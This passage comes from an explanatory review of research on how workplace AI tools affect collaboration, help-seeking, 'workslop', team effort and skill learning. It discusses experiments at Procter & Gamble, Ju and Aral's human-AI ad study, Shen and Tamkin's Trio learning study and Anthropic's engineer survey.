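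Logs also don't record whether anyone considered a task low-value. A three-minute call about a budget figure looks the same whether the caller regarded it as a chore or looked forward to the chat. All four studies estimate the effect of having or using Copilot for any purpose, so none of them can separate the effect of giving it dull tasks from that of giving it interesting ones.

Records of what people ask the AI could help with this. Collab365 Spaces describes a separate study in which researchers classified about 5.5 million Copilot Chat sessions by what the user wanted. Improving existing content was common across occupations, and some of that content might once have gone to a colleague for comments. To find out, researchers would need to match users' sessions with their messages and check whether they sent colleagues fewer drafts after they began polishing them with Copilot. Researchers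 would also have to ask users whether they minded the work.

### Why workers and logs can disagree

In surveys, many workers say that AI takes the place of a teammate, and in the vignette study people were less inclined to consult a colleague after using AI. Both findings are compatible with office workers' logs, which show as much communication as before, or more.

Logs also count contact that AI has created. If a worker sends colleagues six fewer questions a week but exchanges eight more messages about documents they produced with AI, her total rises by two. She may still feel that she talks to people less, because messages about fixing a document don't feel like the conversations she has lost.

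AI can also inflate the number of messages. If Copilot drafted an email for the sender and summarised it for the recipient, the log would include an exchange on which each person spent only a few seconds. Both might have forgotten it if a survey asked them about collaboration a month later.

Workers and researchers also compare against different things. A worker asked whether she collaborates more than she used to will think back to before she had AI, while a researcher compares her with similar people who don't have it. Suppose a company brings its staff back to the office, and contact between colleagues rises by 10% among people without AI and by 4% among people with it. The AI users could truthfully say they collaborate more than before, but a researcher would find that AI had made the increase smaller.

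The studies may disagree partly because they were done at different times. The 66-firm experiment ended in October 2024, when its participants were still new to Copilot and the tool was less capable, while the surveys of teammates and collaboration date from 2025 and 2026. People who have since formed a habit of asking AI first may behave differently from the experiment's participants, who used Copilot in 41% of weeks.

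Researchers could learn more from what people say to each other. *Collaboration Signatures* (2026) uses meeting transcripts to follow items of work from one meeting to the next as they split and merge. Its aim is to find out whether each collaboration has its own way of working, which ordinary records rarely allow researchers to study. With transcripts from before and after a team got AI, researchers could check whether people had stopped bringing certain kinds of problem to their meetings.

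Transcripts miss what people say outside meetings, and employees may speak less freely if they know their words will be analysed. The 66-firm experiment didn't examine any content, to protect the privacy of workers and firms. A less intrusive method would be to ask a sample of workers to note, for a week or two, each time they took a question to AI that they would otherwise have taken to a colleague, and whom they would have asked. Researchers could then compare the notes with the logs of both the worker and the colleague they would have asked.

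## Does a team lose value when AI stands in for a colleague?

Activity records show how much time colleagues spend together, but not whether their work gets worse when that time falls. Researchers have tested this more directly by giving some people a human partner and others an AI tool, then having independent judges rate the results.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G). The experiment ran between May and July 2024, and *Organization Science* published the paper in June 2026. Each participant spent a day in an online workshop, working on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. They had to come up with five ideas for a product, a package or a way to sell a product, then pick the best and develop it into a proposal.

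The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, because P&G normally starts new products with small teams of this kind. People with AI also got an hour of training in prompting. Participants knew the best proposals would go to the leaders of their business unit.

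Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. Quality and emotions are in standard deviations.

| Group | Quality | Proposals in the top 10% | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% (not significant) | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
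| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% (not significant) | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, or better. On the judges' scale, a partner raised the score by about 6% and AI raised it by about 10%.

### What the partner still added

A partner improved a proposal by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. This suggests that P&G would lose almost no quality by replacing the partner with AI. But judging from the reported margins of error, a partner's effect on top of AI could be anything from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of about 0.24, so a partner may have helped as much with AI as without it.

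Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that the gain from AI was 0.37 for people working alone but only about 0.15 for pairs. They suggest that roughly 40% of the solo gain came from help that pairs could also use, and the other 60% from AI doing what a partner would have done. They call this split only indicative, because pairs and individuals used the tool differently.

Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%, and the only group significantly more likely to do so than people working alone without AI. But a pair takes up two people's working day. If the same two people had worked separately with AI, each would have had a 7.7% chance of a top proposal, and the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.923², or about 15%, the same as for the pair. This calculation treats the two attempts as independent. The researchers found that proposals made with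 AI resembled each other more, so a second attempt may be worth somewhat less. Even so, these figures don't clearly show that P&G should keep people in pairs to get its best ideas.

A partner may have been more useful than AI for judging ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a colleague is more likely to disagree, whereas AI tends to approve of its user's ideas. The groups with AI still ended up with better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

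### Expertise and emotions

P&G pairs people from different departments so that each supplies knowledge the other lacks. When people worked alone without AI, those from research and development leaned towards technical proposals and those from the commercial side towards market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. Pairs without AI also tended to produce proposals that were either mainly technical or mainly commercial, probably because one partner dominated, while proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the two.

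AI also made up for inexperience. Among people who seldom worked on new products, a pair without AI did no better than one person alone. One such person with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, about the same gain as a pair with at least one experienced member. People used to get this kind of help from a more experienced colleague, and the experiment didn't test whether they could manage without AI the next time.

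The emotional results also look bad for human partners. People working alone with AI reported a bigger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than pairs without AI, and less anxiety and frustration. But participants had signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who worked without it may have been slightly disappointed. The questions also covered how people felt during the task, not whether they had come to know or trust their partner, so someone could have enjoyed working with AI without getting to know a colleague from another department.

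The experiment measured only part of what a colleague contributes. Most partners hardly knew each other beforehand and worked together for one day, so few pairs had an established relationship to lose. Judges scored the proposals and could not see whether one partner had warned the other about a problem with a different product. P&G had also given money to the Harvard Business School institute involved in the research and had paid one of the researchers as a consultant, though the researchers say they kept full intellectual independence.

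Coming up with product ideas is also not a low-value task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that a workshop on this scale would cost more than a million dollars, and that even a modestly better chance of finding a successful product could be worth hundreds of millions. AI can probably match a partner's contribution more easily on chores such as correcting commas or looking up a figure. But with those chores, more of the partner's value lies in what comes up in conversation, which the P&G scores don't include.

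### What people say to an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recorded what partners wrote to each other. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 people in the US through Prolific and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with another participant or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace, so it could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad.

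The researchers told the agent to pretend to be human and didn't reveal which partners were AI until the end. About 95% of people with an AI partner recognised that it was an AI. Only 58% of people with a human partner thought their partner was probably human, so some people in human pairs may have treated each other like machines.

Ju and Aral used a language model to sort the messages. The share about the task was 25% higher among people with an AI partner than among people with a human partner, and the share that was social or emotional was 18% lower. People gave the AI instructions, such as asking it to generate a picture of someone at a desk. Human partners apologised for going to get coffee and discussed whether blue or green would work better.

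But people with an AI partner also sent 62% more messages overall. By a rough calculation (1.62 × 0.82), they sent the software about a third more social and emotional messages than others sent to a human partner. This may be partly because the researchers had instructed the agent to keep its partner engaged and to ask before acting. A company that counted messages in a shared workspace could mistake one person working with AI for a lively team.

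Social messages between people seem to have been useful. Among human pairs, a person whose share of social and emotional messages was ten percentage points higher submitted about 0.4 more ads, compared with an average of 3.9. There was almost no such link for people with an AI partner. Ju and Aral suggest that rapport helps people coordinate, which software doesn't need. Partners who were working well together may also have had more time to chat.

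### More ads per person, fewer per team

People with an AI partner submitted 5.8 ads each, 50% more than people with a human partner. A human pair made more ads in total than one person with AI, about 7.6, but two people working separately with AI would make about 11.6 for the same payroll.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the extra output is due to AI. Nobody worked without a partner, human or AI, so Ju and Aral can't rule out that one person working alone would also have made 5.8 ads. In that case, the extra output would have come from not having to agree with someone. Working with a human partner would still be slower, but that would be a reason to let people work alone rather than to buy AI.

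A separate group of raters scored the ads on a seven-point scale. Ads made with AI scored about a third of a point higher on text and 0.13 points lower on images. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. Ju and Aral also ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times, and the two kinds performed about equally well. Better text was associated with more clicks, and better images with a lower cost per click, so the differences roughly cancelled out.

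The ads made with AI were also more alike, and people who left more of the writing to AI produced more typical ads. An agency that wants ten different approaches might notice the similarity, though a client who wants one good ad wouldn't.

Both experiments used models from 2024, and today's are much more capable. AI may no longer be weak with images, so human partners probably compare even less favorably now on output alone. But Ju and Aral's participants were strangers, each paid $9 for a single session. They had no working relationship for AI to damage and no colleague who had to use their ads afterwards.

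### When a colleague has to fix the work

At work, someone usually has to use the result. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularised the name “workslop” for AI-made work that the recipient has to redo. It reported a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers that BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab carried out in August and September 2025.

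About 40% of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that people thought it made up 15.4% of the work content they received. The largest share, 40%, came from coworkers at the same level, while 18% went from staff to their managers and 16% from managers to their staff.

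A related preprint, *Workslop*, surveyed 962 full-time US desk workers and found that 38% had received workslop, losing an average of about 3.4 hours a month to it, while 52.7% admitted sending some. The gap may arise because the two questions covered different periods, but some recipients may also have failed to notice that the work was poor, in which case its errors would have spread further.

Workslop is closely linked to low-value tasks because colleagues can value the same document differently. A project manager who considers the weekly status report a chore may let AI write it, and a colleague who plans her week around it then spends time finding out what it should have said.

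The colleague may lose less time than the headlines suggest. Recipients said they spent nearly two hours on each case, but AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* quotes one of the researchers, Alex Liebscher, as saying that this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If the sender saved more than 20 minutes by using AI, the two of them together would have saved time, though the recipient would still be worse off. As when someone takes a routine question to AI instead of a colleague, the sender sees only the effect on herself.

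The cost estimates need the same correction. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 4,000 employees who receive workslop, since $186 × 12 × 4,000 is about $8.9 million. Dividing $186 by the preprint's 3.4 hours gives about $55 an hour, a plausible hourly cost for a desk worker, so BetterUp seems to have counted all 3.4 hours and not only the extra time. If 20 minutes in every two hours are extra, the extra cost is nearer $1.5 million a year.

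The damage to relationships may matter more. About half of recipients thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability, and 42% trusted the sender less. One in three wanted to work with the sender less, and 34% had told teammates or supervisors about it. If recipients do avoid the sender, using AI for a task that never involved a conversation can still reduce contact between two colleagues.

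However, the researchers asked about work that recipients had already judged to be bad. People would presumably also think less of a colleague who sent them a careless report written by hand, but the researchers didn't compare the two. BetterUp also sells coaching, so it benefits if the problem looks large and new.

The preprint's findings on who sends workslop are less useful to a company that sells personal development. Workslop was more common among people who highly trusted AI, but also among those who had little say over how they used it, whose employers encouraged AI use, and who felt less safe speaking up at work. Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’* describes later work by some of the same researchers, who blame pressure from organisations more than individual laziness. Someone afraid to admit she doesn't understand an assignment can use AI to hand in something that looks complete,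 and her colleague will discover the problem later than if she had asked.

### Why replacing one person can discourage the rest

Recipients of workslop know that something has gone wrong, but a manager could easily miss the loss described in *Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025). In the paper's mathematical model, AI replaces one member of a team and the others then make less effort. The paper does not study real teams.

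In the model, a manager chooses who will work on a project, and AI does the work of anyone she leaves out, at no cost. Each team member receives a fixed share of the project's value and the manager keeps the rest, so leaving someone out gives her a larger share of a project that may be worth less. The members then decide how much effort to put in. They all use AI, because it is free and never makes their work worse. They put in effort only if their share of the extra value outweighs the burden of that effort.

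The value of one person's effort can depend on what the others do. Taitler and Ben-Porat give the example of software that needs both the part users see and the part that runs behind it. Good work on one part is worth nothing if the other is missing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal work on a project that is worth $100,000 if all three make a full effort. Each receives 20% of the project's value and the manager receives 40%. The value is $100,000 multiplied by each person's contribution, where a full effort counts as 1. If they make no effort and hand in what AI produces, Ana's and Ben's contributions each count as 0.5 and Cal's counts as 0.9. A full effort takes time and trouble equivalent to $6,000 for Ana, $9,500 for Ben and $1,000 for Cal.

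Cal's effort adds only a tenth to the project's value, so he seems the obvious person to replace. While he is on the team, Ben's effort raises that value from $50,000 to $100,000. Ben gets 20% of the increase, or $10,000, which just covers his cost. Ana also gains $10,000 and Cal gains $2,000, so all three work.

Now the manager replaces Cal with AI. Ben's effort would raise the value from $45,000 to $90,000, but his share of the increase is only $9,000, so he stops making the effort. With Ben's part down to 0.5, Ana's effort would raise the value from $22,500 to $45,000. Her share of the increase is $4,500, less than her cost of $6,000, so she stops too.

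| Situation | Project's value | Manager's share | Manager receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three work | $100,000 | 40% | $40,000 |
| AI replaces Cal, Ana and Ben keep working | $90,000 | 60% | $54,000 |
| AI replaces Cal, Ben stops | $45,000 | 60% | $27,000 |
| AI replaces Cal, Ana and Ben stop | $22,500 | 60% | $13,500 |
| AI replaces everyone | $22,500 | 100% | $22,500 |

The manager hoped for $54,000 but gets $13,500. AI could now do everything Ana and Ben contribute, so she does better to replace them too, but even then she receives little more than half of what she had at the start. Cal was valuable mostly for making it worthwhile for Ben to work, which an appraisal of Cal's own output would not have revealed. Ben was valuable mostly for doing the same for Ana.

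### What the cascade depends on

The result is fragile because the cascade starts only if someone is already close to giving up. If Ben's effort cost him $8,000 instead of $9,500, he would keep working without Cal, Ana would too, and the manager would get her $54,000.

It also requires contributions that multiply. If the three parts added up instead, Cal's absence wouldn't change the value of Ana's or Ben's effort, and they would carry on as before. Many dull tasks are probably closer to this additive case. When AI formats one person's slides, for example, it doesn't usually change the value of anyone else's work.

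Pay matters as well. If the manager had divided Cal's 20% between Ana and Ben, each would have gained $13,500 by working, and both would have continued. The manager would have received $36,000, not much less than with Cal on the team. Most employees earn a salary instead of a share, and many work hard because they take pride in the job or don't want to let a colleague down. Taitler and Ben-Porat leave out such motives, some of which could prevent a cascade. But if Ben worked partly for Cal's sake, replacing Cal could start one.

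The three colleagues must also expect each other to work. Even with Cal on the team, none of them would work if each expected the other two to do nothing. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that a team settles on the best outcome its members can sustain.

Better AI would have mixed effects. If it could do Cal's part perfectly, replacing him would discourage nobody. But if it also raised what Ben could hand in without effort from 0.5 to 0.6, his effort would add less, and he would stop working even with Cal there. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that even almost useless AI can have this effect. But their proof assumes that the worker is exactly indifferent between working and not working before AI arrives, so the slightest change can decide whether the worker works.

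They also simulated 10,000 projects with twelve possible workers each. In about 70% of them, the manager's best choice was a team of ten to twelve people, and teams of one to eight were very rare. The researchers then simulated a short-sighted manager who repeatedly dropped people, each time assuming that the rest would work as hard as before. About 80% of the projects ended up with no people. The simulation multiplied all twelve workers' contributions together, which makes workers depend on each other more than in most offices, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen to a real team.

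Neither experiment was designed to test whether people work less because AI has replaced a colleague. In both, people left much of the writing to AI. Many P&G participants kept more than three-quarters of their final text as AI had written it, and Ju and Aral's participants made 62% fewer direct edits to the text with an AI partner. Even so, the writing improved in Ju and Aral's experiment, as did the proposals at P&G. To test whether replacing a colleague reduces others' effort, researchers would have to replace one member of an established team with AI, leave everyone else's job and pay unchanged, and track the remaining members' effort for months.

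## What happens to skill when AI answers the questions colleagues used to answer?

A team whose members ask AI instead of each other may do equally good work this month but lose some of the learning that comes from asking colleagues. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, cite an estimate that about a sixth of the skill and knowledge people build up over their lives comes from coworkers. Their own study and an earlier experiment with sales staff measured learning from coworkers apart from any use of AI, so they help show how much learning could be lost.

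### What colleagues teach each other

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 experiment at a US company whose sales staff take calls from people who want television, phone or internet services. The company distributed calls at random, yet a seller at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. Staff attributed much of the difference to knowledge, such as how to work out what a caller needs and when to suggest a product.

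The researchers paired up 653 sellers for four weeks and randomly assigned the pairs, by manager, to one of four groups. In the first group, each person used worksheets to describe their hardest call, ask about their partner's and write down the partner's advice. Pairs who handed these in could have a free lunch together. In the second group, pairs competed for prizes worth about $50 by raising their joint sales. The third group got both the worksheets and the prizes, and the fourth got only a partner.

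| What the pair got | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Twenty weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheets and lunch | +24% | still 18–21% higher |
| Prizes | +13% | no detectable difference |
| Both | about the same as worksheets and lunch | still 18–21% higher |

The gain from the prizes probably came from extra effort, since it disappeared when the prizes ended. The gain from the conversations lasted, which suggests that people had learned something. Weak sellers with strong partners gained the most, while the strong partners' own sales held steady because they usually had time to help between calls. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* gives a more cautious figure for the average gain, more than 15%, which also lasted at least 20 weeks.

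These sellers could have asked each other for advice before the meetings. In surveys, they said they knew who the best sellers were and expected that help from them would raise their own sales. One said an "intimidation factor" had kept her from asking until the meetings gave her an excuse. Some newcomers ask a chatbot because of a similar fear of looking incompetent. AI should therefore be compared with workplaces where many questions never reached an expert even before AI.

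Helping was more of a burden at the large US online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied. Its software engineers must have colleagues review their code before it goes live, and the reviewers comment on problems and suggest improvements. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, this difference stopped mattering, so the researchers could measure how much feedback the teams that had sat together lost compared with the split teams.

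Before the offices closed, engineers who sat with their team got about 24% more comments on each program than those who did not. Most of that gap disappeared after the closure, and the researchers estimate that sitting together increased feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. They found no such change in comments from people outside the team, so differences in the teams' projects are unlikely to explain the result. New and young engineers lost the most feedback.

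The comments seem to have taught lasting skills. While everyone was working from home and getting similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their team were 2.4 percentage points less likely to add files that the company later deleted, a sign of wasted or badly written code. Across the company, 15% of programs included such files.

Sitting together reduced experienced engineers' output. Those who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main code than experienced engineers on split teams, and this difference vanished when the offices closed. The difference is large, since engineers there typically write about two such programs a month. The company also lost some of the benefit when engineers left. During the closures, 1.2% of the engineers who had sat with their team left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of those from split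 teams. An employer that considers the lost output of its senior staff, but not the skills that junior staff take elsewhere, will be tempted to let AI answer the juniors' questions.

Emanuel and colleagues also found that a ten-minute walk reduced feedback as much as being several states away. They studied distance, not AI, but if such a small inconvenience discourages people from consulting each other, having a chatbot at hand might too.

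### How AI can pass on skill

The best evidence that workers can learn from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support agents, most in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large US software company. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, some of the agents got an AI tool built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI.

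The tool could spread good agents' habits because it learned from their chats. According to *Generative AI at Work*, its makers trained it on a large collection of past chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. Top agents often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, for example, which takes longer at first but makes them less likely to spend time on the wrong problem. Such habits are hard to write down as instructions, but a model can learn them from thousands of examples. During a chat, the tool linked to the company's technical documents and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

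A weak agent got something like a strong colleague's answer without using that colleague's time. This avoids the trade-off at the online retailer, where experienced engineers did less of their own programming to help others.

Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved most, by about 30%. With the tool, agents who had been in the job for two months performed as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

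Managers decided when each agent got the tool. Agents who got it had been resolving 2.0 chats an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 among those who never got it, so the researchers compared changes in each agent's performance rather than levels. Staff at the AI firm told them that managers mostly tried to avoid training a whole team at once, so the order in which agents got the tool probably had little to do with who was about to improve.

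A beginner with good suggestions may perform well without learning anything, and the Procter & Gamble experiment did not rule this out. But during technical outages of the support tool, agents still did better than they had before they got it, and the gains were largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. Both findings suggest that agents learned from the suggestions, although those who followed them most closely may also have been the most eager to improve.

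Customers of agents with the tool were less likely to ask for a manager, so managers may have joined fewer chats. The researchers didn't report whether agents took fewer questions to their managers or to each other. Supervisors in the industry spend an average of at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker agents, so they might welcome the relief, but they might also see less of what a new agent finds difficult.

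Managers also held weekly feedback sessions with each agent, for example to explain a new software bug or a change in tax rules. Because the agents were learning from people as well as the tool, the results can't show how well they would have learned from the tool alone.

The tool offered no suggestion when it had too few past chats on a subject, so someone still had to solve new problems first. The best agents, who were the most likely to find new solutions, increasingly followed its suggestions, even though this made their chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the model may be less effective on new problems if top workers contribute fewer ideas of their own.

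Weaker workers seem to rely on AI tools most. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions about 39% of the time and the strongest fifth about 18%. The weakest agents have the most to gain from good suggestions but also the most to learn, so it matters whether they learn anything by following them.

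### How AI can weaken learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI affects people learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a set of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone had instructions and could search the web, and afterwards took a quiz on Trio without AI.

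The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it, or 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The difference was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned how Trio works by solving these errors themselves.

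The researchers also watched screen recordings of the programmers with AI and sorted them by how they had used it.

| What people did with AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
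| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find faults or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations learned much more than people who asked only for code or fixes. The two people with the highest average first had the AI write the program, as did the four who handed over all the coding, but they then asked questions about it.

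These groups are tiny, though, and people weren't assigned to them. Programmers who grasp ideas quickly may be more likely to ask about ideas, and if so, telling everyone to ask for explanations would help less than the table suggests.

By a rough calculation, the seven people who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as people who had no AI, but not more. The scores in the table average about 51% when weighted by the number of people. People without AI scored 15 to 17 points higher, which puts them at about 66% to 68%.

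The experiment took about an hour and the quiz came right after the tasks, so the results don't show what people would have known a month later. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. None of them needed Trio for their job, and someone who did might try harder to understand the code. Newer tools can write and test whole programs with little human input, and Shen and Tamkin expect these to reduce learning further. Shen did this work on a fellowship at Anthropic and Tamkin is employed there, but the result does little to help the company sell AI.

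The main limitation for judging what colleagues contribute is that the people without AI worked alone, so the study didn't compare AI with human help, as Shen and Tamkin point out. A colleague who fixes the program for a beginner may teach as little as an AI that writes it, while one who asks what the beginner has already tried may teach more than either.

The support agents' gains during outages seem to conflict with the programmers' quiz scores, but the two groups learned in different ways. A support agent handles similar problems for months and decides, with a customer waiting, whether each suggestion makes sense. The programmers did each task once and could hand in code they hadn't read. Lasting gains may also be unusual. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment in which AI improved people's writing but the gains didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone, and another in which consultants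 without technical training lost their new data skills when they no longer had AI.

### What engineers at an AI company noticed

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with Claude. One employee, who now asked far more questions than before, estimated that 80% to 90% of them went to Claude. Suppose this person used to ask colleagues ten questions a week. If 85% now went to Claude, colleagues would still get ten only if the total rose to about 67. If the total rose to 40, they would get only six. Asking more questions therefore offsets sending most of them to AI only if the increase is very large.

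About half of the staff said their collaboration hadn't changed. Several said mentoring had, because Claude could give junior staff much of the coaching that senior engineers used to give. One senior engineer was sad that juniors asked fewer questions but believed they got better answers and learned faster. That may be true, but the engineer now hears fewer of their questions and so is not in a good position to judge.

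Other engineers were less sure that they themselves were learning. One explained that when you trace a difficult fault on your own, you also read irrelevant documents and code and gradually learn how the whole system works, whereas Claude goes straight to the fault. Another could no longer recall details about a tool when talking with teammates, because they now relied on AI to explain it.

A senior engineer felt safe using AI because years of programming without it had taught them what a correct answer looks like. They thought that if they had used it earlier in their career, they would have had to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. A security engineer described a clever solution from Claude whose danger only an experienced person would recognise. The drug company's staff could also draw on experience when they checked AI drafts of applications. Junior staff who learn less from their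 colleagues and their own mistakes may therefore also become worse at using AI safely.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in its employees finding Claude useful. Their answers weren't anonymous, and the company warns that staff may have exaggerated the benefits, so the complaints are probably more trustworthy than the praise. People with strong opinions may have been more willing to take part, and few workplaces use AI as heavily as Anthropic does. The models available in August 2025 were also much weaker than today's, so engineers may now take more of their questions to AI.

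Colleagues sometimes learn from each other without asking a question. Fortune (2026) reports that members of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found that work could become lonely when they spent so much time with AI agents. The team introduced pair-programming lunches. Fung, an engineering head at the company, said she learned something every time she watched someone work. She couldn't have asked Claude about a technique she didn't know existed.

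### Do beginners learn from dull tasks?

Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some support to the SINTEF report's idea that routine work trains newcomers. The two tasks were to write a timer that prints a message every second and a function that handles missing records. An engineer who knew Trio well would probably regard both as chores. Newcomers who worked through them learned how Trio works, while those who had AI do them mostly didn't. An Anthropic engineer similarly worried about missing the chance to learn from an easy version of a task and then struggling with a harder one.

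Tedium alone doesn't seem to teach people much. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who retyped AI-written code took longer than those who pasted it in, but scored no better on the quiz. In an early trial, programmers without AI lost time on general points of Python unrelated to Trio, so the researchers gave everyone hints about these in the main experiment. A newcomer who uses AI to avoid this kind of difficulty probably loses little.

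A dull task is most useful to a beginner when she has to work something out or when it puts her in contact with someone who explains things. Suppose a new employee at a water department proofreads a report on an old pipe. She sees how an experienced engineer justifies a repair, and can ask why the repair can't wait another year. If she only renumbers the pages, she learns almost nothing, and the department may as well leave that to software.

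A task can also be dull for the person who does it and instructive for someone else. At the online retailer, the reviewer had been at the company longer than the code's author in 70% of reviews. One manager said the company asked senior engineers to explain their reasons so the author would learn from them. A senior engineer could still see reviewing as a distraction from her own programming and give it to AI. Her junior colleagues would then lose her feedback even if they had never asked a chatbot a question. AI might give them more comments than she did, and sooner, but they would have less reason to talk to her.

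AI may also give beginners explanations they would never have got from a colleague. The sellers in Sandvik and colleagues' experiment kept their questions to themselves until someone arranged a meeting. A beginner too shy to approach anyone could ask a chatbot the same questions, and would learn more than before if she asked for the reason as well as the answer. A beginner with a patient mentor has more to lose by asking a chatbot instead.

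There is still no direct evidence comparing how much beginners learn from AI with how much they learn from a colleague who answers the same question. To find out, researchers could randomly assign new employees to take routine questions to a mentor, to an AI tool, or to the tool first and then to a mentor to discuss its answer. After six months, all of them would do some typical work without AI, including a problem none of them had seen before. The researchers would also need to test whether the newcomers knew whom to ask about subjects outside their own work, and to record how much time the mentors spent, because a small gain in skill might not be worth that time.

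## Can employers automate dull tasks and keep colleagues working together?

Armstrong and Shah advise employers to minimise drudgery by using AI on bottlenecks that workers and managers agree they would be better off without. Some organisations instead tried AI on tasks that workers enjoyed, and the workers resisted. Armstrong and Shah also advise employers to preserve teamwork, even where AI would let one person do a whole team's work. Teamwork provides mentoring, lets people learn together and builds trust between colleagues who may need each other for something else.

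Employers can easily automate dull tasks and keep colleagues working together when those tasks are solitary. The Norwegian manager who merged old customer bids by hand could give that work to AI without leaving anyone out. But when the dull task is itself a consultation, automating it also removes the contact between colleagues. At the property company Gamma, brokers may be as tired of asking for market figures as the technical team is of supplying them. Both groups may then agree to end the requests, even though they would also lose the occasional useful warning.

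Employers can sometimes have AI answer routine questions and arrange separate time for colleagues to talk. Suppose brokers send a technical team 200 requests a month, and each takes ten minutes of a broker's time and ten of the team's, or about 67 hours in total. AI now answers them, and once a month ten brokers and two technical staff spend an hour discussing what brokers are looking for and which figures are easy to misread. The meeting takes 12 working hours, so the company still saves about 55. But a broker who misreads a figure may advise a client weeks before the next meeting, so the arrangement would probably preserve trust and shared learning better than it would preserve timely warnings.

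### Letting colleagues see the AI conversation

In their vignette study, Chow et al. varied whether coworkers could see the worker's conversation with the AI tool. When the conversation was private, participants' help-seeking score was 0.31 points lower on the five-point scale, and their comfort with involving Sam was 0.34 points lower.

The difference in help-seeking between private and visible AI use is larger than the average effect of using AI, which was a fall of 0.24 points. About half of the AI scenarios were private and half visible, so by a rough calculation, private use lowered help-seeking by about 0.39 points compared with working without AI, and visible use by about 0.09. If real workers behave the same way, letting colleagues see AI conversations could prevent most of the fall in help-seeking.

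Participants said it was easier to ask for help when their conversation with the AI was visible to colleagues. Sam could read the conversation, so one participant could ask for help "without me having to explain it from scratch". Another felt the conversation proved they had already tried to solve the problem. Some worried less about admitting that they used AI, because colleagues already knew. One participant said that asking for help after using AI privately "felt more vulnerable" and more like an imposition on the colleague's time.

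Other choices an employer might make had almost no effect on help-seeking. It differed by about 0.04 points between having AI do the whole task and having it assist, and by about 0.03 points between a general chatbot and a tool that drew on company information. Judging from the reported significance levels, a true difference above about a tenth of a point is unlikely in either case. Telling staff to use AI only for suggestions therefore probably wouldn't preserve much contact between colleagues. Keeping company documents out of the tool might matter more for questions that only an insider can answer.

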